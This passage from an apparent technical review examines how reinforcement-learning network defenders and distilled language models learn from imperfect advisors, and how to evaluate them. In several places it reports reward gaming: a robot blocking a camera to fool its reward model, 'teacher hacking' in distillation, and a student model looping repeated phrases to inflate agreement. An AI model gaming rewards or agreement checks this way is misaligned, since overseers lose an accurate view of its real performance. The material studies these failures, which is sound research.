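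The best action can also be missing from the list. In Ask the Expert, for example, the CAGE 2 advisor's vocabulary does not include decoys. The team did not run a version that included them, so it is unknown whether the omission weakened the defence. The agent can still learn to use decoys from the environment reward, whereas I2C-GRPO has no such fallback for an unlisted finding during training.

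### Advice for situations the agent does not meet

A list that was right for the situation in which the expert wrote it can be wrong for the one the agent is in. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a learner may visit states that are rare in its teacher's demonstrations, especially after a mistake. For example, a defender that misses a break-in at step 10 might face a half-compromised network at step 20, a situation that would be rare in recordings of a competent defender.

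Errors in a teacher's advice also persist when the advice is stored and reused. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, where they study a way of training language models that collects a teacher's feedback once and reuses it throughout. However, a teacher that gets a problem wrong may still give good guidance on some of the steps, and their method for picking out the learnable parts improved scores in mathematics and programming by up to 2.7 percentage points.

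A theoretical result supports continuing to consult the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) compares learning from a fixed set of demonstrations with learning from an expert who responds during training. The paper proves that continued interaction has a sharp advantage when the expert's feedback is noisy, and its experiments on synthetic and language tasks support this finding.

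*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on imitating a flawed teacher. Distillation trains a small "student" language model to imitate a larger "teacher". Usually nobody can tell whether the student is getting closer to the truth or only to the teacher, because there is no exact record of the right answers. Tiapkin and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the truth as the responses of a third model, the "oracle".

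In their main experiment, the oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million. The teacher and the student first learned from the oracle's responses to 25,000 prompts asking for summaries of news articles. The student then trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, making 50 passes over 200,000 prompts with one stored response each. The team measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts held back from training.

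The student kept getting closer to the teacher. Its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew, so a plot of one distance against the other is U-shaped. Tiapkin and colleagues call this *teacher hacking*. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples and gets worse on new ones, because the student kept getting closer to the teacher even on new prompts.

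Several changes reduced the problem:

- When the teacher or the student wrote fresh responses for each pass, the distance from the oracle did not start to grow.
- Stopping after one to three passes also avoided the decline.
- With the same total number of responses, using more prompts and fewer responses per prompt worked better.
- Adding a second or third stored response to each prompt brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

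The team also found a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh responses, the student's distance from the teacher followed a straight line against training time on a log-log plot. With stored responses, the distance departed from that line when teacher hacking occurred. This sign could be useful where no oracle is available, but a CAGE researcher can test the defence in the simulator.

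The experiment separates agreement from truth unusually clearly, but it measures distances between the probabilities of small language models, so it is not direct evidence about network defence. It also tests a narrower problem than the one in the 90/10 example. The same flawed teacher did much less harm when its responses were fresh, which suggests that repeated training on a limited sample caused the decline. Fresh advice would not help an agent whose advisor makes the same mistake every time it sees a rare state.

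On this evidence, both security methods have some protection, because Zloof and colleagues make only one pass over their data and Martinez and colleagues keep asking for new advice about states their agent has recently visited.

### Agreement through wording or easy situations

An agent may also satisfy the check for agreement without doing what the expert meant. I2C-GRPO makes this possible because it does not penalise unsupported findings, but Zloof and colleagues did not measure whether the trained agent did so. Agents in other fields have fooled their evaluators. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model. The CAGE defender in Ask the Expert picks from a fixed set of actions, so it can't use wording to satisfy the check.

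An agent can influence which states it meets next, and so which advice applies. It might raise its agreement with the expert by moving into situations where agreeing is easy. Researchers have observed something very close to this in language models. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and the teacher gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, based on everything the student has written so far. Training rewards the student for choosing words to which the teacher gives a high probability.

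As training went on, more of the student's answers to mathematics problems fell into repetitive loops. One answer repeated the sentence "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards.

Repetition made the student and the teacher agree. In a controlled test, the team took phrases that the student had repeated in real answers and varied how many times each appeared before a fixed continuation. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models' probabilities for the next word are identical. Sixteen repetitions lowered the divergence by a factor of 63. The teacher also became more certain of what came next. When the team let the teacher continue looping answers, it carried on the loop in 93% of cases. The teacher would presumably not have started such a loop,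 but once the student had, another repetition was the most predictable continuation.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether agreement was a useful place to learn from. The teacher in this experiment had 8 billion parameters and the student 1.7 billion. Accuracy is the average over eight attempts at each problem and nine sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9% |
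| Standard on-policy distillation | 6.9% |
| Only the 60% of words with the closest agreement | 7.2% |
| Only the 20% of words with the strongest disagreement | 14.6% |
| The team's corrected method, TIDE | 20.3% |

The teacher scored 36.6%, so the student had much to learn from it. Training on disagreement alone improved accuracy but lengthened the already rambling answers from about 22,000 to 30,000 tokens.

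Part of the remaining problem was that the student almost never chose some of the words the teacher ranked highest. Where the teacher's first choice was outside the student's top 16, the student typically gave it a probability of about 0.0002. A reward for agreement cannot reinforce a choice that the agent never makes. When the team trained the student directly on the teacher's top choices at the positions with the largest gaps, accuracy rose to 18.3%. A ranked list for network defence could have the same problem if the best recommendation is an action the agent has almost stopped taking.

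Standard distillation worked with a different student that started out much closer to its teacher, raising accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7%. Yu and colleagues tested only these two pairs of models, and only on mathematics. They conjecture that training itself drives the student into loops. This fits their measurements well, though the student was already looping in about a sixth of its answers before training.

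None of this involved a network defender or a ranked list. The nearest equivalent in CAGE is the hypothetical loop of repeated break-ins.

### Errors that do no harm

Not every mistake in a list matters, and some may even help. Shang and colleagues reach this conclusion by working out which choices gain probability under policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of their analysis, the push on a choice's underlying score is

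push = current probability × (reward − average reward)

Shang and colleagues identify two kinds of harmless error. The first is a mistaken reward that is still below the agent's initial average. An action with such a reward generally won't gain probability, so the exact size of the mistake matters little unless the action was actually the best one. This is why an expert who ranks two bad actions in the wrong order usually does no damage. The second is a mistaken reward for an action the agent hardly ever takes, which changes the agent's behaviour little because the action's low probability makes the update small.

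In the team's proof of the second guarantee, the probability at which an error is certain to be harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. This worst-case bound is probably loose, but it suggests that an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

The helpful errors involve mediocre choices. Shang and colleagues gave the best choice a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69 for these three groups, so the average reward is −0.44. The push towards a choice is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the best choice and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one, which is 26 times as much. Once the agent makes the mediocre choice nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and there is very little push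 to improve. The agent can stay there arbitrarily long if the best choice was unlikely enough at the start. If the mediocre choice is wrongly given a reward of −1, the agent goes straight to the best one.

By the same argument, giving a bad choice a middling reward can be a harmful error that is easy to miss. If the agent already makes that choice often, training can stall there, even though the best choice has the highest reward. Training can therefore be slow even when the reward ranks every policy correctly.

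Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training a language model with GRPO to satisfy two requirements in each response. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it stuck meeting only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. The team also found cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

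Rank weights give partial credit. On a list of four findings, a question that matches only one finding earns 0.25 under equal weights. Under squared weights, it earns 0.53 if that finding is ranked first and 0.13 if it is ranked third. Squared weights therefore give the agent less reason to settle for a mediocre question that it already asks often. This may be part of why they outperformed equal weights in alert triage, though Zloof and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this effect. In Ask the Expert, the half-weight bonus for Restore is also partial credit and could slow an agent's switch to Remove, unless the bonus is too small to matter.

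The theory covers a single situation with a fixed set of choices, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients. A network defender moves through many situations, and its choices affect which ones come next. The result about unlikely choices also doesn't show that ranking errors in rare states are harmless. A state may come up in only 10% of steps, but an agent in that state may well choose the action that the list wrongly puts first. That action is then both likely and highly rewarded, so it falls into neither of the two harmless categories.

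## Other ways of learning from an advisor policy

A bonus for following advice affects an agent only when it takes a recommended action. The designer can also use advice in at least four other ways. They can restrict which actions the agent may take, change the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), add the recommendation to the agent's input, or let the advisor choose some of the actions. The choice of method affects how much harm wrong advice does and whether the agent can outperform its advisor.

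| Where the advice enters | Effect on the learner | If the advisor is wrong | Can the learner surpass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Recommended actions earn extra reward | The bonus competes with the environment reward | Yes, if the bonus is small or ends |
| Allowed actions | Other actions become unlikely or impossible | The learner has to take the bad action | Only once the restriction loosens |
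| Loss function | Training raises the probability of recommended actions | The learner copies the mistake | Yes, if the loss also reflects rewards |
| Input | The learner observes the recommendation | The learner can learn to ignore it | Yes |
| Who acts | The advisor takes some steps itself | The bad action happens directly | Depends on the rule for sharing control |

### Four methods in one simulator

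*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) compared the first four in CAGE 2. The advisor, or "teacher", was a PPO agent trained for only 100 episodes, so that it would be useful early but weak enough for both the guided agents and plain PPO to overtake it. Each version trained for 500 episodes in each of ten independent runs.

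The bonus version added 2.5 points when the learner took the recommended action and 1.0 when it took another action on the recommended host. In one variant the bonuses stopped at episode 40, and in the other they shrank by 10% every eight episodes. Neither variant differed noticeably from plain PPO. All three reached about 60 points by episode 500, not counting the bonuses. The standard CAGE 2 reward can't exceed 0, so the team must have changed or rescaled it, which makes it hard to tell how large a 2.5-point bonus was relative to the ordinary reward.

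Masking changes the probabilities from which the learner draws its action. The team multiplied the probability of every action except the recommended one by a number m, which they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. With m = 0 the learner can only take the recommended action, and with m = 1 the mask has no effect. The learner earned about 50 points from the start, but its score fell to about 40 as m rose. A less restrictive mask, which allowed any action on the recommended host, gave lower early rewards but a smaller drop.

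A drop is unsurprising. While m is 0, the learner only ever takes the recommended action, so PPO has nothing to compare that action with, and the learner can behave well without having learned to. If its own probability for the recommended action is still 2% when m rises to 0.25, its chance of taking that action falls from 100% to about 8%.

The auxiliary loss works on the learner's probabilities during training:

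loss = σ × PPO loss + (1 − σ) × (−log of the learner's probability for the recommended action)

The team started with σ = 0, so the learner only imitated the teacher, and raised σ by 0.25 every eight episodes. A variant removed the teacher's part abruptly after 24 episodes. Both versions matched the teacher by about episode 20. Plain PPO took about 110 episodes to do so and caught up with the guided agents by about episode 180.

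Finally, the team added the advisor's recommendation to the learner's input as a single number, a binary code, or a row of zeros with a 1 marking the recommended action. None of these helped. The team used LIME, a tool that estimates how strongly each input influences a decision, to examine one state at eight points in training. With the single number, the learner's top-ranked action at episode 500 matched the recommendation, but that input ranked only 20th in influence and counted slightly against the action, so the match was probably a coincidence. An agent that relied on such an input would still need its advisor after deployment.

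The bonus and the auxiliary loss produced very different results from the same recommendations. One possible reason is that an untrained agent rarely takes the recommended action, so it rarely earns the bonus. Suppose it chooses evenly among the 145 actions of standard CAGE 2. In the simplified analysis of Shang and colleagues, the push from a bonus is the action's probability times its advantage, which here is about 0.017 for a bonus of 2.5. The push from the auxiliary loss is one minus the action's probability, about 0.99, whether or not the agent took the action. PPO rescales these quantities in practice, but the auxiliary loss still has a clearly stronger effect early in training.

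The speed-up is real only if a teacher already exists. The teacher had already used 100 episodes, so a guided agent needed about 120 in total to reach a level that plain PPO reached in about 110. Tholl and colleagues acknowledge the drawback of having to train twice. In the auxiliary-loss version, they also changed how strongly training encouraged varied choices, first increasing and then reducing that encouragement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

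### Two bonuses with different results

Martinez and colleagues found faster learning with a much smaller bonus, but their experiment differed in almost every other respect too:

| | Tholl and colleagues | Martinez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | PPO agent trained in the simulator for 100 episodes | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a prompt written for each attacker |
| Advice | A recommendation for each observation | Occasional advice for each host |
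| Largest bonus | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Steps that can earn it | All, while the guidance lasts | Only those with a newly compromised host |
| Timing | Full strength from the start, then withdrawn | LLM advice from about episode 410 until the end |
| Length of training | 500 episodes | About 3,000 episodes |
| Comparison | Plain PPO | Plain PPO and potential-based bonuses |

The episode counts for Ask the Expert assume one copy of the simulator. If episodes in both experiments lasted 100 steps, the whole experiment by Tholl and colleagues ended at 50,000 steps, the earliest checkpoint that Martinez and colleagues report. In one variant of the Tholl experiment, the teacher stopped influencing the reward long before the LLM in Ask the Expert gave any advice.

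The baselines also left different amounts of room for improvement. Plain PPO overtook the weak teacher after about 110 episodes, so from then on a bonus for copying the teacher rewarded the learner for following a worse policy. In Ask the Expert, plain PPO was still losing 89.7 points per episode against B-line after about 1,000 episodes, so sensible advice could have helped.

Any of these differences, or the different rewards, might explain the results. Neither team tried the other's bonus size or advisor. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, but together they show that a bonus for recommended actions doesn't reliably speed up learning in CAGE 2.

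### A language model as the teacher

The weak PPO teacher had to learn the simulator before it could teach. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, replaced it with an LLM. They wrote 100 questions about compromised networks, chose the best response to each by hand, and tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on security text. The best, Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, scored 45.5 out of 100. It scored only 18 when the same questions were written as sentences instead of structured data.

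An automatic measure of text similarity was a poor way to grade the answers. It gave 0.87 to an answer that ignored a compromised operational server, but 0.76 to one that suggested a reasonable alternative to the team's own choice. The team therefore graded the answers by hand.

The LLM also favoured hosts with "enterprise" in their names over the more important operational server, even when instructed otherwise. When the team replaced the names with neutral labels, the LLM favoured hosts near the top of the list. The team then listed the hosts in order of importance and added each one's distance from the operational server, so much of the teacher's prioritisation came from the people who wrote the prompt.

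Before using the LLM in training, the team tested three pairs of methods with a trained agent as the teacher. Giving the learner a bonus and the recommendation as input showed no early gain. Masking plus the recommendation as input started well but fell below plain PPO after the guidance ended. Masking plus the auxiliary loss kept the good start and avoided the large drop, presumably because the learner was trained to prefer the actions the mask made it take. The team chose this pair for the LLM and withdrew the guidance completely by episode 64.

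With one recommended action per step, the learner became far too confident. The team compared its probabilities with those of agents that had learned alone:

| Training | Most likely action | Second most likely |
|---|---|---|
| 80 episodes of LLM guidance only | 99.96% | 0.03% |
| 100 episodes of plain PPO | 21.64% | 8.53% |
| 10,000 episodes of plain PPO | 54.86% | 21.91% |

PPO improves by trying different actions. With a 99.96% probability on one action, the learner would try another only about once in 2,500 visits to that state, so it would have little chance of discovering that the LLM was wrong. The team suspects that this overconfidence also caused the unstable results they saw thousands of episodes later.

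The team then used the LLM's own uncertainty. They took the probabilities that the LLM gave to each valid action and each valid host as it wrote its answer, multiplied them to get a probability for every action-host pair, and trained the learner to match the whole distribution. Just after the guidance ended, this learner's average reward was about 68, compared with 59 for the version with single recommendations. It started at about 55, while plain PPO started at about 25 and took until about episode 4,800 to catch up, which the team counts as a saving of roughly 4,500 episodes. The guided learner and plain PPO had about the same final performance.

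This is encouraging, because an advisor that answered fewer than half the test questions well still gave the learner a much better start. The refined prompt may have made the advisor more accurate than it was on the test. However, the multiplication can distort the advice. Suppose the LLM gives similar probabilities to restoring a server and analysing a desktop. If it writes "restore" first, its host probabilities will favour the server, so the product gives weight to analysing the server, which was neither of the two options.

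Asking the LLM at every step is also slow. A new answer took about 3.69 seconds on a powerful machine, so 64 episodes of 100 steps would take about 6.6 hours of LLM time if no answers were reused. A run of Ask the Expert needs only 13 queries.

### Advice on the learner's own states

An auxiliary loss is a form of imitation, and imitation can fail badly when the expert's examples cover only the states the expert visits. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar states. In a 100-step episode, it fails on an average of one step if it can recover immediately, but about 37 if each mistake leads to unfamiliar states where it keeps failing.

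Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, for this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the procedure, each round begins by collecting states with a mixture of the two policies:

acting policy = β × expert's policy + (1 − β) × learner's policy

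The expert then labels every state in the new data with the action it would have taken there, including states that the learner reached by mistake. The learner trains on these examples together with those from all earlier rounds. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

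Ask the Expert resembles DAgger in asking for advice about states where the agent has recently done badly. I2C-GRPO doesn't do this, because its training situations all came from another model's investigations. DAgger improves only which states the advice covers. Its learner still tries to match the expert's action and has no reward that could reveal the expert's mistakes, so it copies bad advice too and cannot deliberately surpass the expert.

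### Costs instead of rankings

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike. A ranked list puts them in order but still leaves out how costly each one is. Suppose an intruder has an ordinary account on the operational server and is about to get root access. The table gives invented costs for the rest of the episode, and analysing is disastrous because it gives the intruder time to succeed with Impact:

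| Action | Cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | 1.0 | 1 |
| Restore | 1.1 | 2 |
| Analyse | 12.0 | 3 |

Now compare two learners that both choose Remove most of the time. The score for rank uses squared weights of 9, 4 and 1, divided by their total:

| Learner | Choices | Agreement with the top action | Average score for rank | Average cost above the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Remove 80%, Restore 20% | 80% | 0.571 | 0.02 |
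| Ben | Remove 90%, Analyse 10% | 90% | 0.586 | 1.10 |

Ben agrees more with the expert and scores higher for rank, but his mistakes cost 55 times as much. Heavier penalties for third place would correct the order of the two learners here but make it wrong in other situations. For example, if Analyse cost only 1.15, the ranking would be the same, but Ben's average extra cost would be 0.015 and he would be the better defender. No fixed set of rank weights can put the two learners in the right order in both situations.

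AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), trains on the costs of actions. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), the method tries out an action at a random moment in an episode, lets the expert continue, and records the total cost from that moment on, known as the cost-to-go. After the first round, it does this in states that the learner's own policy reaches, as in DAgger. The learner then trains to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, so it concentrates on avoiding the mistakes that add the most cost.

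This can make the learner better than the expert. If the expert would always restore the server in the example, DAgger would train the learner to do the same. With AggreVaTe, the learner would switch to Remove, because removing the process and then letting the expert continue costs 1.0 instead of 1.1.

A flawed expert can still make the recorded cost misleading, because that cost includes everything the expert does afterwards. For example, a decoy might look useless if the expert never uses the time it gains. Each trial also gives only one noisy total for one action, so accurate costs require many trials. A simulator makes this possible, but the trials would be slow if the expert were an LLM that takes several seconds per step. A ranked list takes much less time to get, which is a good reason to use one as long as its limits are clear.

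### Advisors that see more than the learner

An advisor can give perfect advice that the learner can't use. Suppose a certain alert is a false alarm 50% of the time, comes from an intruder with an ordinary account 30% of the time, and from an intruder with root access the other 20%. Only the advisor can see which is true. It does nothing about false alarms, removes intruders with ordinary accounts, and restores the server if the intruder has root access.

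A learner that imitates this advisor sees the same alert each time, so it learns to do nothing half the time, remove 30% of the time and restore 20% of the time, at random. Say that leaving an ordinary intruder in place costs 5 points and leaving one with root access costs 10. Restoring costs 1, and analysing costs 0.3 for the delay but reveals the truth:

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Advisor, with full knowledge | 0.20 |
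| Analyse first, then respond correctly | 0.50 |
| Always restore | 1.00 |
| Imitate the advisor's choices | 2.55 |

The best action for the learner is Analyse, which the advisor never takes because it already has the answer. Neither more demonstrations nor DAgger would help, because the labels would still come from an advisor with different information.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls this the imitation gap. Its method, ADVISOR, combines an imitation loss with an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and continually adjusts their balance during training, so the learner can imitate where the advice is usable and explore elsewhere. ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two in grid worlds, simple multi-agent simulations and realistic 3D environments.

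The gap may matter in CAGE. In Ask the Expert, the itemised reward may reveal compromises to the LLM that the agent's observations miss. A bonus for restoring a host that looks clean to the agent would then be confusing. Tholl and colleagues' LLM teacher read a text description of the network, while the learner received a numerical summary, so some recommendations may have depended on details that the learner couldn't see. Their earlier PPO teacher worked from the simulator's observations, as the learner did, and probably had little or no such advantage.

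### Combining policies and sharing control

Another option is to keep the advisor's opinion separate from the reward and combine it with the learner's policy when choosing an action. Griffith and colleagues proposed this in 2013 as *policy shaping*. An advisor approves or disapproves of actions the learner has taken, and is right with probability C. If an action has received d more approvals than disapprovals, and the judgements are independent, Bayes' rule gives

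probability that the action is right = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

The learner multiplies its own probability for each action by this number and rescales the results. With C = 0.8, the number is 80% after one approval and about 94% after two. Since the environment reward is unchanged, the learner can still learn which actions work and outweigh moderate advice.

The formula assumes that the advisor's answers are independent, which is dangerous when the advisor is an LLM. If the LLM makes the same mistake five times, the formula counts the answers as five separate pieces of evidence and gives the bad action a 99.9% chance of being right. A person who repeats a misunderstanding would cause the same problem.

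Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, combine two policies after training. They added three critical servers to CAGE 2 and left them out of the environment reward, so an ordinary PPO agent had no reason to protect them. A second policy scores every action by how much it immediately protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those servers. The defender then acts on a mixture:

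final policy = (1 − α) × PPO policy + α × protective policy

On a network of 16 hosts, the defender chose a protective action on nearly every step with α = 1 and on about 51% of steps with α = 0.5. These rates are close to what the formula implies, because α sets how often the protective policy chooses the action. The higher α was, the worse the defender scored on the ordinary CAGE reward.

The team also trained PPO agents with a bonus for protective actions. These agents chose protective actions less often, on about 91% of steps with the largest bonus, but they often kept the critical servers safer and lost less of the CAGE reward. Agreement with the protective policy was therefore a poor guide to which method protected the servers best. This may be because the protective policy looks only one step ahead, while a trained agent can learn to stop an attack earlier. The team trained separate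 PPO agents for each network size. On the largest networks, these agents chose protective actions much less often than on the small one, while the mixture chose them about as often.

In a final version, PPO acts until the attacker has affected a critical server, and then the protective policy takes over completely. This combined agent chose protective actions on only about 52% of steps, but it brought losses of confidentiality and integrity to near zero within 20 steps. It always reacts at least one step late. These mixtures can't correct a bad protective policy, because learning has already finished. However, an operator can remove the policy's influence at once by setting α to 0, whereas removing the influence of a bonus from a trained agent would take more training.

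### Following an advisor only where it does better

Several methods try to estimate during training where an advisor is reliable, so that the learner can follow it only there. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner with several advisors. For each state, the method compares the expected return if each advisor acted until the end of the episode with the expected return under the learner's current policy, and uses the highest of these values as the standard for that state.

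The learner should imitate an advisor that would get more reward than it would from the current state, and otherwise keep learning from rewards. For example, it should imitate an advisor that would get −3 when it would get −5 itself, but not one that would get −8 when it would get −4. The method also looks one step ahead for an action that improves on every available policy, so the learner can surpass its best advisor. With no advisors, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

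Nobody knows these values in advance, so the method estimates them by letting the advisors act. Liu and colleagues report that, in eight simulated control tasks, it performed better than earlier methods that choose among advisors. The estimates will be least reliable in states the agent rarely visits, where an advisor's mistakes are also most likely to go unnoticed.

*Soft Action Priors* (Centa and Preux, 2023) takes a related approach with a single teacher. The method learns a trust weight between 0 and 1 for each state that scales both a bonus and an auxiliary loss. It adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the agent's predictions of future reward, so the teacher should get less weight in states where its advice doesn't fit the observed rewards.

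### Deliberately corrupted teachers

Centa and Preux also tested the effect of wrong advice in a few important states. They generated 1,000 small grid worlds, trained an expert in each, and replaced its advice in 3, 5 or 10 states with advice that favoured the worst actions. They chose states that the expert valued highly, which tended to lie near the best route.

Three bad states were enough to make ordinary imitation methods do worse than learning without a teacher. An expert came across about 130 different states during training, so the advice was wrong in only about 2% of them, although a typical route took just ten steps. The versions with trust weights still did better than learning without a teacher. With three bad states, the average weight was 0.30 in those states and 0.43 in the others. The gap is small, partly because the weights for rarely visited states stayed near their starting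 value of 0.5.

This is the closest experimental support for the concern that a list can be right almost everywhere and still make a poor target. It comes from grids where the researchers deliberately put the errors in harmful places, so it doesn't show how often an LLM would make errors like these.

They also tested teachers without added errors in five simulated robot tasks, with 20 runs each. Ordinary imitation made no progress in two tasks, while the adaptive method beat plain PPO in four. The best rate for adjusting the trust weights varied between tasks, so someone choosing a rate for network defence would have to test several or already know something about the advisor's quality.

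Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, damaged teachers in a more general way, by adding random noise to all their network parameters. His method adds an imitation loss to PPO, so the student learns from both the teacher and the environment reward. He compared it with two methods that only imitate, one on states the teacher visits and one on states the student visits. The tests covered four Atari games and four games from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels, with five runs each. Scores are fractions of the undamaged teacher's score:

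| | Atari | Procgen |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged teacher | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Imitation on the teacher's states | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Imitation on the student's states | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Imitation plus PPO | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Students that also learned from rewards surpassed the damaged teacher but did not recover the original performance. The students in this test had larger networks than their teachers. With undamaged teachers, such students reached 1.10 on a wider set of eleven Atari games and 1.04 on Procgen. The size of the combined method's advantage on Atari is uncertain because its 95% interval, 0.48 to 0.80, overlaps with the interval for the better of the other two methods, 0.30 to 0.64. The comparison also includes no students without a teacher, so it can't show whether the damaged teacher was better than none.

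In a separate test on the Atari games, Spigler varied the weight of the imitation loss. Larger weights sped up learning but produced worse final policies. This trade-off is expected, since a student that must stay close to its teacher has less room to surpass it.

In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) also study imperfect experts. They train an agent on recordings that show the states an expert passed through but not the actions it took. The agent uses a confidence estimate to choose whether to learn from the expert or from its own experience. Their agents earned up to 130% more reward than a standard method without an expert, and could surpass the expert. This approach could suit security teams that keep logs of a network's condition but no clear record of each analyst's decisions.

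The alert-triage experiment with reversed lists is still the closest test of deliberately bad advice in security. Both CAGE studies by Tholl and colleagues used weak teachers, which is a useful but easier test because the learner can easily overcome a weak teacher's errors once the guidance ends. An advisor that is usually excellent may lead the learner to stop trying the alternatives that would reveal the advisor's rare mistakes.

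## Testing whether the agent defends or only agrees

The metrics already produced during training are a poor way to detect an advisor's mistakes. The shaped reward (the environment reward plus the bonus) can rise while the defence gets worse, as in the hypothetical loop of repeated break-ins. The agreement rate contains no information about the network. In the experiment by Mujtaba and colleagues, the critical servers were often safer with agents that chose protective actions less frequently.

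The environment reward on its own is a much better measure, and Martinez and colleagues use it to score their agents. But it is still a designer's estimate of good defence, and Bates and colleagues list several doubtful choices in the CAGE 2 formula. If the attacker has root access on the operational server, the defender loses 1 point per step, the same as for an enterprise server, although the attacker is then one action away from Impact. Root access on an operational host loses the defender only 0.1 points per step, the same as on a desktop, although the host is much closer to the target. Restoring a desktop loses as many points as leaving the attacker on it for ten steps, which discourages the defender from stopping an attack on the machines where it starts.

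### One yardstick for altered rewards

The same three researchers had dealt with part of this problem in 2023. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, they modified CAGE 2 to produce two rewards at every step, an altered one for training and the original one for scoring. Agents trained on different rewards could then be compared on the same scale.

Scoring the agents on the original reward exposed harm that the altered reward might have hidden. One version multiplied the 1-point and 10-point penalties by ten and left the 0.1-point penalty for a lost desktop unchanged. Against B-line, agents trained on this version scored −15.7, about the same as the −16.0 of agents trained on the original reward. Against Meander, they scored −42.2, compared with −17.0 for agents trained on the original. Perhaps the desktop penalty had become too small relative to the others for the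 agents to protect desktops from an attacker that sweeps whole subnets. However, dividing every penalty by ten did slightly more damage without changing the proportions, so the cause may be how PPO handles the size of rewards.

The team also tried a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. With the bonus, average scores were about two points worse against both attackers. Earlier work had found curiosity helpful against B-line, but that was before the organisers fixed two bugs in the simulator. The fixes alone lowered the winning entry's score against B-line from −13.8 to −16.0 after retraining, so scores against the same attacker are comparable only within one version of the software.

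### Compromises within a step

By 2026, Bates and colleagues had stopped using the original reward to measure performance. One of their objections is that a simulator runs the attacker's and the defender's actions in some order but calculates the reward only at the end of the step. Suppose two machines are compromised, the attacker takes a third, and the defender then restores one. The reward reflects two compromised machines, although there were briefly three.

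Their *ground-truth score* uses the larger count:

score = max(compromised machines during the step, compromised machines at its end)

A lower score is better. The score doesn't depend on the training reward, so it can compare agents trained on different rewards. It requires the simulator's hidden state, so it is useful for testing, but a defender couldn't calculate it on a working network.

The correction can be large. In one of the team's set-ups, the attacker moves first and succeeds on 90% of steps, but the defender immediately restores the machine. With a reward of 1 point for each step that ends with a clean network, this defender gets a perfect 100 per episode. Its ground-truth score is 0.9, because the attacker holds a machine for part of nearly every step.

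### Sparse and dense rewards compared

Bates and colleagues used the score to compare five rewards. *Sparse* rewards are zero except in a few kinds of situations, while *dense* rewards change with nearly every gain or loss. The team ran most of the experiments in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines arranged in a line. The defender could scan the network or restore a machine, and in the extended version it could also place a decoy. The team varied who moved first, trained 25 agents for each combination and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes.

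They repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, and with a second algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action and picks the highest. The scores below are averages, and those for Yawning Titan cover every network size and turn order in the version with decoys:

| Reward | Points per step in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan, PPO | Yawning Titan, DQN | MiniCAGE, PPO | MiniCAGE, DQN |
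|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Sparse positive-negative | The same, and −1 if all are compromised | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 | 5.98 | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 3.80 | – | – |
| Complex dense | The same, with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 5.44 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

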